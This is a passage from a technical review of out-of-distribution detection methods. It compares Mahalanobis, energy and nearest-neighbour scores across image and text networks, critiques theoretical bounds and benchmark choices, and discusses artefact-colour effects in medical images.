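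An example shows how much the choice of score matters. The features of familiar inputs are normally distributed around (0, 0), with variance 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second. A novel input has the features (0, 0.03). The table compares the novel input's distance from the mean with the distance that 95% of familiar inputs stay within.

| Measure | Novel input | 95% threshold | Verdict |
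|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.03 | 1.96 | Familiar |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 9 | 5.99 | Novel |
| The same, with 0.01 added to each variance | 0.09 | 3.8 | Familiar |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance after erasure of the second coordinate | 0 | 3.84 | Familiar |

The input is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance than about 98% of familiar inputs. It stands out under the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared deviation, 0.0009, by the variance, 0.0001. Engineers often add a small constant to the variances because inverting a covariance matrix with entries near zero is numerically unstable. Here the constant is a hundred times the variance of the second coordinate, so the input looks familiar again. The engineer could undo this by choosing a smaller constant. But if training had erased the second coordinate, the input would have exactly the same features as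 the most typical familiar input, and no constant would help.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found differences that a real network had shrunk but not erased. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and split its 512 feature directions by variance. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using the nine directions with the highest variance, as high as with all 512. It reached only 20.5% using the other 503, where guessing would give 10%. Yet a Mahalanobis score restricted to those 503 directions separated CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, the same as with all 512.

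These scores used a single Gaussian for all the familiar data. Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the comparison with the original score of Lee and colleagues, which has a separate mean for each class. Its AUROC was 0.881 with the top nine directions and 0.941 with the rest, compared with 0.893 for the Euclidean distance. Lee and colleagues derived their score from a model of how the network classifies, but its success here came mainly from directions that barely help classification. Lee and colleagues also improved their results partly by using earlier layers, which does not conflict with the limit because a score that uses those layers draws on more than $z$.

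Rescaling does not help when variation along many irrelevant directions hides the difference. Suppose there are 512 independent features, each with variance 1, and novel inputs differ only by a shift of three standard deviations along one of them. That feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations along all 512 features. It averages 512 for familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of 32, and the shift adds only 9 on average. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.58, although the features still contain the whole difference. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which feature to use.

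Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that the nearest-neighbour distance fails in a related way because high-variance directions dominate it. Their remedy, D-KNN, splits the features into a high-variance part and a residual, then measures a nearest-neighbour distance in each. It expresses both distances in standard deviations of the scores for familiar inputs and takes a weighted sum. The table shows the share of novel images that passed as familiar under each of four scores, in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes.

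| Score | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01% | 87.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 44.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| D-KNN | 2.3% | 32.0% |

The result for digits shows that the features still contained the information that distinguishes them from familiar inputs. The energy score also shows this, since it gives $D \ge 0.949$ for the same digits, all of which the Mahalanobis score accepted. If training had erased the difference, no reweighting could have produced these gains.

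In a network trained on ImageNet, D-KNN lowered the average share of novel images accepted as familiar from 57.1% to 54.6%, but raised the share from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O, a collection chosen to be difficult. Peng and colleagues prove that D-KNN's error vanishes as the spread of familiar scores goes to zero, assuming that novel scores stay a fixed distance from familiar ones. If training shrinks the signs of novelty at the same rate as the familiar spread, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

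### The distance-failure theorem

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues set out to prove that the nearest-neighbour distance must fail when training compresses the features. They write $z_\parallel$ and $z_\perp$ for the parts of a feature vector inside and outside the class subspace. The average squared length of $z_\perp$ is at most $\tau^2$, and familiar and novel features differ by at most $\varepsilon$ within the subspace. The theorem then limits the gap between the two distributions of scores:

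$$W_1\big(S(z_{\text{familiar}}),\, S(z_{\text{novel}})\big) \le L\varepsilon + 4L\tau^2$$

Here $S$ is the distance to the k-th nearest training feature, and $L \le 1$ limits how fast $S$ can change as $z$ moves. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that the scores in one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

The proof has three steps.

1. Dropping $z_\perp$ from two feature vectors changes the distance between them very little, because $z_\perp$ is short.
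2. Within the class subspace, novel features lie almost where familiar ones do, so their distances to the training features are similar.
3. Adding the two small discrepancies limits the gap between the scores.

The idea is sound, but the theorem's bound is too tight. The first step of the proof gives an error proportional to $\tau$, while the theorem has $\tau^2$, which is much smaller when $\tau$ is small. For a counterexample, suppose familiar features are packed so densely in the class subspace that the distances between nearest neighbours are almost zero. Novel features project onto the same places in the subspace but lie 0.1 away from it. With $\varepsilon = 0$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the theorem allows a gap of at most 0.04, but the actual gap is 0.1. A term proportional to $\tau$ would fix this. The proof also needs $z_\perp$ to be short for novel inputs, which the theorem does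 not state.

More seriously, the counterexample shows that detection can be perfect even when $W_1$ is small. Its scores are about 0 for every familiar input and 0.1 for every novel one, so the AUROC is 1. $W_1$ measures how far apart the scores are, while AUROC depends only on their order. A small $W_1$ means poor detection only if the gap is also small compared with the spread of familiar scores. Neural collapse shrinks that spread too, so the theorem by itself does not prove that detection fails.

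Yang and colleagues extend the argument to the Mahalanobis distance with a constant $\lambda$ added to the variances. The part of the squared distance that comes from outside the class subspace is at most $\lVert P_\perp(z-\mu_c)\rVert^2/\lambda$, where $P_\perp$ keeps only the component outside the subspace. In the numerical example above, with $\lambda = 0.01$, this bound is 0.09, which explains why the detector missed the novel input after the constant was added. The bound grows as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, the squared distance is 8.2, and the detector flags the input again.

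They present the theorem as a diagnosis of why standard scores fail, and do not claim that their bounds are tight or that no scoring rule could recover the signal. With ResNet-50, the average FPR@95 for images from other domains across their eight datasets was 52.69% with the energy score, 34.98% with the nearest-neighbour distance and 25.55% with the Mahalanobis distance. The last figure implies that the average $D$ is at least 0.69.

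### The null space of the output layer

The energy score loses information at one further step, between the features and the class scores. If $\ell = Wz + b$ are the class scores, the energy is

$$F(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$$

Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues point out in *FEVER-OOD* that two inputs have the same energy whenever the difference $\delta$ between their features satisfies $W\delta = 0$. These differences form the null space of $W$, which has $d - \mathrm{rank}(W)$ dimensions for $d$ features. Their CIFAR-10 network has 128 features and ten classes, so at least 118 dimensions have no effect on the energy. Those dimensions also have no effect on the highest class probability or any other score that uses only $\ell$. The output layer is one more stage of processing, so $D$ can fall between the features and the class scores but cannot rise.

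Even outside the null space, some directions have little effect on the class scores. A change of length $r$ along the direction corresponding to the smallest singular value of $W$, $\sigma_{\min}$, changes the scores by only $r\sigma_{\min}$. Isaac-Medina and colleagues therefore add a penalty on $1/\sigma_{\min}$ to the training loss, and insert a linear layer before the output layer to reduce the number of features.

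They tested these changes on VOS, a method that trains the energy score on synthetic outliers. On CIFAR-10, reducing the features to 96 and using the penalty cut the average share of novel images accepted from 33.66% to 28.22%. The standard deviations over five runs were 2.21 and 4.18 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Reducing the features to ten without the penalty raised the share to 37.61%. For ImageNet-100 they used Dream-OOD, which trains on generated outlier images. The share fell from 39.33% to 36.50% with 100 features and the penalty, but rose to about 65% with the penalty alone.

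The inserted layer cannot remove the blind spot from the whole network. Because it is linear, it and the output layer together still map 128 features to ten class scores, ignoring at least 118 dimensions. When the inserted layer outputs ten features, the output layer may have no null space of its own, but the inserted layer has already discarded those 118 dimensions. The gains must come from another effect of the changes, such as different features in the layers below or better synthetic outliers. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that having too few features interferes with synthesizing outliers, which would explain the poor result with ten.

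A large null space is harmful only if novel inputs differ from familiar ones mainly within it. In Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, the energy score classified most house numbers as familiar but almost no digits. The digits evidently changed the class scores greatly, while the house numbers differed from photographs in ways that the nearest-neighbour distance captured better.

### Geometry and the Mahalanobis distance

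No fixed weighting of directions works for every network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) compared publicly available image networks, using ImageNet as the familiar data and five collections of novel images. They recomputed the Mahalanobis score with only the highest-variance directions and then with only the lowest. In one vision transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, the low-variance directions accounted for most of the performance, much as Kamoi and Kobayashi had found. Some other networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed nearly all the directions.

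A large average difference between familiar and novel inputs along many directions did not guarantee good detection either. Of two fine-tuned versions of one network, the one with larger differences detected novel images no better than the other. The 512-feature example suggests that this is because the average difference doesn't reflect how much scores vary between inputs.

Training data also affected how well the score detected novel images. Janiak and colleagues tested a version of the score that first rescales the lengths of the feature vectors. Its average FPR@95 was 45.5% for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet and 35.8% for one trained on ImageNet-21k first. Classification accuracy didn't reliably predict detection performance, since networks whose accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points often detected novel images about equally well.

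Two properties of the familiar features predicted performance better. One is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, roughly the number of directions in which a feature vector's nearest neighbours spread out. The other is the slope $s$ at which the variance within classes declines from the direction with the most variance to the direction with the least. Lower values of the product $m|s|$ went with better detection across networks and versions of the score. Janiak and colleagues used the product to choose how strongly to rescale feature lengths, which required no novel examples and usually improved on the standard choices.

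The product is useful for choosing a network or adjusting a score, but it cannot show whether the trained features preserve a particular kind of novelty. It depends only on the features of familiar inputs, so its value is the same whether the features of novel inputs are far from those or identical to them.

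## New classes close to the known ones

When a tester checks whether a network's features preserve the signs of a new class, the result depends on which class the tester picks. Images from datasets unlike the training data can stand out by their style alone, so near-distribution tests use new classes that share as much as possible with the known ones. If the features ignore the few differences that remain, little else in the image can show that the class is new.

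### How testers choose nearby classes

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 often serve as novel data for each other. Both contain photographs 32 pixels wide, and they share no classes. *DUO* (2026), which describes a detector that uses features from an image generator, notes that such pairs often share low-level statistics and object-like structure. For ImageNet, the current version of OpenOOD uses two near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. Li and colleagues use ImageNet-OOD, which draws on the larger ImageNet-21k and leaves out classes that overlap in meaning with ImageNet's thousand. A tester can also hold out some classes from one collection and train on the rest, so that familiar and novel images come from the same source.

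Researchers disagree about what counts as near. OpenOOD lists the OpenImage-O collection as far from ImageNet, while *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) lists it as near. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) replaced such judgements with distances between collections, computed in the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They used these distances to sort the collections into near, middle and far groups, and placed house numbers, which OpenOOD counts as far from CIFAR-10, in the middle group. This method is consistent, but CLIP's features also ignore some differences, so a collection that differs only in those ways will look near regardless of how the tested network responds to them.

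### Dogs and cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images from those classes correctly. When they then tested it on dog images, the Mahalanobis score separated these from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a plot of the two feature directions with the most variance, the dog images lay almost entirely on top of the cat images.

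The training task explains why, since a network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by fur, legs or a rounded outline, all of which dogs also have. Nothing in the task rewards it for responding to the shape of the muzzle. Still, a plot of two directions cannot rule out a difference in the other 510, and the AUROC evaluates only one score. The experiment shows that the detector failed and makes it likely, but not certain, that the features caused the failure.

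A network can mistake a new class for a known one even when the two don't look alike to people. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network on automobiles and trucks and again tested it on dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. A network trained only to separate two kinds of vehicle may have few features that would take unusual values for a dog. This test used class probabilities rather than feature density, so the dogs' features may still have differed from those of trucks.

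### Splitting the error of a score

To separate failures of the features from failures of the score, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle. This is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and novel features and then ranks held-out ones. No real detector has such examples. They compared it with the ordinary Mahalanobis score and with a version that uses only some of the feature directions. For that version, they pooled the familiar and novel features, found the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. The error of the ordinary score then splits into three parts:

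$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{PCA}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{PCA}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Each $A$ is an AUROC, and $A_{\text{PCA}}$ is for the version of the score that uses selected components. If the AUROC were 0.70 for the ordinary score, 0.82 for the PCA version and 0.88 for the oracle, the total error of 0.30 would consist of 0.12 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant features and 0.06 from other causes.

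Li and colleagues applied this to two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals as novel data. Selecting components raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. In the vision transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle, so the problem with the 512 independent features also occurs in real networks.

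An engineer can't just adopt the selected version, because which components work best depends on the novel data. In the smaller transformer, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. Two published scores, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to discount irrelevant directions using familiar data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they worked little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score for the transformers.

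The size of the "irrelevant" part also depends partly on the procedure. If novel features have a different mean from familiar ones, pooling the two adds variance along the line between the means, so the selection is more likely to keep that direction. The gain therefore comes partly from knowing where the novel data lie and partly from dropping directions that don't matter.

### Whether the remaining error is irreducible

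Li and colleagues write that no feature-based method can avoid the oracle's error, which they call irreducible. This error was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest of the twelve networks in their comparison of model sizes.

Calling an oracle's error irreducible is too strong. The best possible score on the same features has an AUROC at least as high as the oracle's, apart from sampling error. The oracle's error is therefore an upper estimate of the unavoidable error, but proving irreducibility would require a lower bound. Suppose the familiar features form two tight, equal-sized clusters at −1 and +1, and every novel feature is near 0. A linear classifier can only rank inputs from left to right or from right to left, so its AUROC is 0.5. A score that measures distance from 0 has an AUROC of 1. A new class that falls between two known ones could produce this arrangement.

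In practice, the restriction to linear classifiers may not matter much. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, trained both a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers to recognise novel features. They used eleven networks for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100, and averaged over near and far sets. For the "seen" columns below, they trained on half of a novel collection and tested on the other half. For the "unseen" columns, they trained only on the other novel collections.

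| Score | ImageNet, seen | ImageNet, unseen | CIFAR-100, seen | CIFAR-100, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| Two-layer network | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.745 |
| VarRatio, no novel examples | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |

The two-layer network did hardly any better than the linear classifier on ImageNet and slightly worse on CIFAR-100, so the linear oracle is a reasonable estimate of what a classifier can learn from these features. However, the collections did not include ImageNet-OOD, and far sets make up more than half of each average.

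The oracle also uses only the last layer of features, and earlier layers may retain information that the last one has lost. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that replacing the last layer with a single earlier one gives small and inconsistent gains at best. Combining layers seems more promising. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), adding intermediate layers to the final one raised the AUROC on every collection. Textures were easier to detect in earlier layers, while NINCO was easiest to detect at the final layer. The extra layers may therefore help less with new classes than with changes in appearance.

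The oracle is too generous in another respect, as the "unseen" columns show. On CIFAR-100, the linear classifier fell from 0.945 to 0.747 when it met a collection it had not trained on. It then did worse than VarRatio, a score with no novel examples and no adjustable constant:

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\big(d_c(x)\big)$$

Here $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, computed on features scaled to length one. The score is high when an input is far from its nearest class and about equally far from all classes.

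Lee and Kang conclude that the classifiers had mostly learned to recognise particular collections of novel inputs. One collection may lie close to the known dogs and another close to the known vehicles, and a classifier trained on the first learns to label inputs near the dogs as novel. To test this, they gave one linear classifier an input's distances to all the classes in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size, which hides which class each distance belongs to. When the classifiers were moved to an unseen collection, the first one's AUROC fell by 0.083 on ImageNet and 0.168 on CIFAR-100, while the second one's fell by 0.031 and 0.068.

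For a linear classifier there is a formula for this loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the mean of the familiar features to the mean of novel collection $t$, with lengths and angles measured as in the Mahalanobis distance, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average displacement of the other collections. If separation is measured by $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

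$$d'_{\text{seen}} - d'_{\text{unseen}} = \lVert \Delta_t\rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

With a displacement of length 2, the AUROC on a seen collection is 0.92. Lee and Kang found an average cosine of 0.42 for inputs that reveal which class is near, which would lower the AUROC on an unseen collection to 0.72. For inputs that do not reveal this, the average cosine was 0.91, which would lower the AUROC only to 0.90.

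The 5% figure for DINOv2 could therefore be too high or too low. A nonlinear score, or one that uses several layers, might reduce it. But some of the oracle's success may come from quirks of ImageNet-OOD unrelated to new classes in general, though these should be limited because its images come from a closely related source.

### Classes held out at random

Holding out some classes of a single collection removes most of these quirks. In their Adjacent OOD benchmark, Yang, Yu and Desell treat a random quarter of the classes as novel, train on the rest and repeat this with three different splits. They argue that almost every real system faces this kind of novelty. For example, medical images collected today don't include diseases that appear later, and a new disease may look much like an old one.

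The experiments used three collections of photographs: about 36,000 of faces with seven expressions, about 16,000 of cars in 196 classes such as "2012 Tesla Model S", and 101,000 of 101 dishes. The same face can appear with a familiar expression and a novel one, so the familiar and novel photographs may overlap almost completely in everything except the label.

The baseline was a ResNet-50 trained with class labels, which scored each image by its highest class probability. The other methods did not use these labels. One used SimCLR, and another trained a network to recognise how far an image had been rotated. In the diffusion method, an image generator filled in masked parts of a picture, and a poor match with the original counted as a sign of novelty. CLIPN, a modified CLIP, required no training on the familiar images and compared each image with the names of the known classes. The table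 gives the average AUROCs.

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, highest class probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest-neighbour distance | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation, nearest-neighbour distance | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, best of three scores | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

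On faces and cars, the methods that learned without labels performed close to chance, as the label blindness theorem predicts for training tasks unrelated to the classes. SimCLR's features seem to contain a little information about car models, since its AUROC of 0.525 varied by only 0.004 between runs. They contain more information about food, probably because colour and texture help both to match two crops of a photograph and to identify the dish.

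The comparison does not isolate the effect of labels, because the baseline differs from SimCLR in its score as well as its training. Using a nearest-neighbour score on the features of the network trained with labels would have been a cleaner comparison. The baseline also performs poorly in absolute terms, with an FPR@95 between 81% and 89% on the three collections. When Yang, Yu and Desell applied the same procedure to CIFAR-10, whose classes look very different from each other, SimCLR with the nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.776 and the baseline 0.853. Learning without labels therefore hurts performance much less when the features that distinguish images also distinguish classes.

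CLIPN's results depend on its earlier training. It did well on cars and food and poorly on faces. Its training images included many cars with the make and model in the caption, and many dishes with their names. Images with "angry" in the caption often showed no human face, and one showed a fist. CLIPN is called zero-shot because it needs no examples of the user's classes, but where it worked, its training images probably already included many of the supposedly novel classes, captioned by name.

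Labels do not guarantee success either. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues also tested their single-domain networks on a held-out third of the classes. With ResNet-50, the energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.90 on satellite images, but all three were close to 0.67 on food. Because such different scores gave such similar results, the features are a more likely cause of the weak result on food than the scores, though only an oracle could test this directly. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.664 on food here, against 0.788 in the Adjacent OOD experiments. Both used the same collection, but with different splits and training procedures, so a single near-distribution AUROC is hard to interpret without these details.

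### The effect of scale

In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan argued that good near-distribution detection required large vision transformers and further training on the labelled familiar data. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) found that newer networks no longer need that further training. They left the weights of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, unchanged and fitted a single Gaussian to its features for the familiar images, without using class labels. Their ImageNet test used 200 of the thousand classes as familiar data.

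| DINOv3 model | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 vs. SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 vs. NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Barkley and colleagues also tested a more elaborate detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and measures the local shape of their density. On the two ImageNet tests, the average difference between the detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small network to 0.005 with the large one. They conclude that feature quality matters more than the choice of score once the network is large enough.

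Barkley and colleagues measured ordinary scores, while Li and colleagues were describing the oracle's error when they found that networks gain features for recognising new classes extremely slowly as they grow. The two findings seem to conflict, but they could both hold if a larger network arranges its features so that a simple score can use more of what they contain. Two detectors can also agree when neither is close to the limit. In the largest DINOv2 model, Li and colleagues still found a large gap between the oracle and the best of six standard scores.

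Scale often comes with more varied training data, so the novel classes may not be new to the network. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21k were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21k, while their accuracy on ImageNet was almost unchanged. DINOv3 was likewise trained on a broad range of images, probably including many of the object types in the tests. Its high scores show that features can separate nearby classes if training never required the network to ignore the differences, but not that a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks could detect a dog.

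Results are lower for networks whose final training was on the ImageNet classes. Across Lee and Kang's eleven networks, VarRatio had an average AUROC of 0.820 on the near sets and 0.938 on the far ones, and it accepted 60% of near novel images at the 95% setting. The highest class probability reached 0.772 on the near sets. In three networks, an add-on score in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) raised the AUROC of the highest class probability from 0.735–0.768 to 0.781–0.800. For CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang found that VarRatio did slightly worse on near sets, with 0.765 compared with 0.781 for the highest class probability. The detector in *DUO* averaged 0.835 over four near tests with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, while another detector that uses a diffusion model averaged 0.794.

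Broad pretraining helps less when the familiar data are specialised. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a collection of 3.1 million images for testing detectors on industrial material. Three detectors based on CLIP did poorly on one of the simpler tasks, which involved almonds. CLIP also classified the familiar images poorly, which suggests that its features lacked the relevant detail for both known and new classes.

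### Language models

Scale also helps with text, mainly when the novel texts are close to the familiar ones. Barkley and colleagues tested the Qwen3 language models on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, where the novel requests express intents absent from the familiar data. With the single Gaussian, the AUROC rose from 0.856 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 for the one with 4 billion. BERT, a much older language model, reached 0.791. When the novel texts came from different collections, BERT did slightly better than the largest Qwen3 model, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.951.

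Even with better features, detection depends on the choice of score. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) treated ordinary social media posts as familiar and hateful ones as novel, and used nine numbers to summarise how a small Qwen3 model's internal state changed from layer to layer. With the two groups matched for length, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples separated them with an AUROC of 0.644. The Mahalanobis distance from the ordinary posts, computed from the same nine numbers, had an AUROC of 0.444, which means it ranked hateful posts as more familiar than ordinary ones more often than not.

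The reason is that the average squared distance of a group from the reference point has two parts. If $\nu$ and $C$ are the group's mean and covariance, $\mu$ is the mean of the reference posts and $P$ is their inverse covariance with a small constant added before inversion, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu)^\top P (z-\mu)\big] = (\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{tr}(PC)$$

The hateful posts had a more distant mean, which increased the first term, but they were so tightly clustered that the second term more than offset this increase. When Saghir spread out their features to match the spread of the ordinary posts, the AUROC rose to 0.545. This adjustment explains the failure, but it can't be used as a fix because it requires knowing which posts are hateful.

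Matching for length made a large difference in some of the other tests. One published score, adapted to input text, separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919. This fell to 0.530 when the messages were of similar length. Most of the score's apparent success came from length, which a spammer can easily change.

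## Novel content in parts of the input that the task ignores

An input can contain something new that the training task did not require the network to represent. A network can learn to classify tissue slides without learning to detect whether its input is a tissue slide. A network that classifies moles needs to represent features of the mole, but it can ignore a pen mark on the skin beside it because the mark does not change the correct answer.

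### Images from other domains

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, the paper with the theorem on single-domain training, Yang and colleagues also introduce Domain Bench, a set of eleven single-domain collections that includes tissue slides, satellite images, playing cards and yoga poses. For each collection, they held out a third of the classes and trained on the rest, using five random splits. They used the held-out classes as novel inputs from within the domain, and digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, everyday photographs and chest X-rays as novel inputs from outside it.

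The table gives the average FPR@95 for ResNet-50 over ten collections. It leaves out Rock, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier.

| Score | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |

Random scoring would give 95%, so the networks do respond to a change of domain, and on average they respond to it more than to a new class. The rates are still poor for images that no person would confuse with the training data. Yang and colleagues used the OpenOOD v1.5 software, which counts novel inputs as positive, so a Mahalanobis detector set to catch 95% of the foreign images would also flag about one ordinary image in six, and an energy detector would flag about two in five.

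In some collections, new classes were easier to detect than images from other domains. When the highest class probability was the detection score, networks trained on satellite images had an FPR@95 of 41.3% for unseen types of land and 49.8% for non-satellite images. A new type of land differs from the known types in attributes the network had to learn, whereas a handwritten digit may differ mostly in attributes it did not need to learn.

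For networks trained on tissue slides, the average FPR@95 over all eight outside collections is 53%, with a range from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures, which is no better than chance. The figure for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is 38.2%, but the paper's abstract gives 53% as the MNIST result for networks trained on medical images. Close-up textures may resemble stained tissue in the fine patterns that the network uses, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

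Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images with the same label, but this did not solve the problem. The FPR@95 for other domains was 32.9% with the nearest-neighbour distance and 34.7% with the Mahalanobis score, both worse than in the table. The random colour changes used in this training may be the cause, but these networks were also trained from scratch instead of from ImageNet weights, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

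### Ink marks and colour charts

An ordinary image with one foreign item in it is a more difficult case. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied photographs of skin lesions in which a doctor had drawn on the skin or placed a colour chart beside the lesion. They trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones using only photographs without drawings or charts, then tested whether detectors flagged the photographs that had them.

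The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people count the passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many fail to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are attending to. Anthony and colleagues found a similar pattern in detectors, which were better at flagging artefacts close in colour to the lesion.

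Researchers compared 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks, which included lesion images, chest X-rays, and photographs of pills and metal nuts. For each benchmark, they trained 25 networks with different random seeds. They labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact in each and measured how far that colour was from the average lesion colour, a reddish brown. They classed red, orange and yellow as similar to the lesion colour, and green, blue, purple, black and grey as dissimilar.

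With the Mahalanobis score, the reported AUROC is 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The table compares red ink with all other ink colours combined, and charts of similar colours with charts of dissimilar ones.

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
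| Length of the feature vector | 0.751 | 0.529 | 0.624 | 0.581 |
| Highest class probability | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |

Averaged over ink and charts, AUROC was 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones among the 17 methods based on hidden features, and 1.5 points lower among the 13 methods based mainly on the network's output. Many output-based methods were already close to chance on the charts, so their AUROC had less room to fall. Only one of the 40 methods showed no drop on any of the skin benchmarks. It reconstructs the image with a separate diffusion model and measures the reconstruction error, so it doesn't depend on the classifier's features.

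Photographs with red charts might differ from those with black charts in some other way, such as the clinic they came from. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts without changing their texture. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.938 when they turned the similar charts black, and rose from 0.954 to 0.961 when they gave the dissimilar charts the colour of a lesion.

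The chest X-ray experiment tested whether the preference comes from training. The networks learned to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region. Anthony and colleagues added a small square at a random position, covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 6.31% lower on average for the darkest squares than for the brightest. The researchers then darkened the heart in every training image and trained new networks. With these networks, the AUROC was instead 4.28% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. The squares were the same in both tests, so the reversal is strong evidence that the appearance of what a network is trained to recognise affects which additions are easier to detect.

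The size of the effect is less certain. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone. Testing 25 networks makes a fluke of training less likely, but all were tested on the same 22 photographs, so the result could still reflect something unusual about those images. On the chart benchmark, which has about 950 similar and 1,190 dissimilar images, the Mahalanobis gap was only 1.3 points. The metal-nut test adds little evidence because it has only eight images of each ink colour, and the paper labels blue as the similar colour in one place and black in another. Anthony and colleagues also chose the best network layer separately for each type of artefact, which an engineer could not do without examples of that artefact. At some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

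### Whether the misses matter

Under Zhang and colleagues' standard, a detector should accept a photograph with ink on it, because the lesion's correct label is unchanged. That is not reasonable here, because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. In their conference slides, Anthony and colleagues report a diagnostic accuracy of 90.8% on familiar images and 74.3% on out-of-distribution ones.

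They argue that a detector should flag images with artefacts even when the classifier is right, because an artefact can hide or distort the evidence needed for a reliable diagnosis. Detectors tended to miss the common ink colours. The collection has 1,481 photographs with only purple ink and 839 with only black.

### Where the signal lies

To explain the effect, Anthony and colleagues split the features of a hidden layer into principal components, as Li and colleagues did for their oracle comparison. For each component $k$ they measured how well it alone separated similar from dissimilar artefacts:

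$$I_k = \max(\text{AUC}_k,\; 1 - \text{AUC}_k)$$

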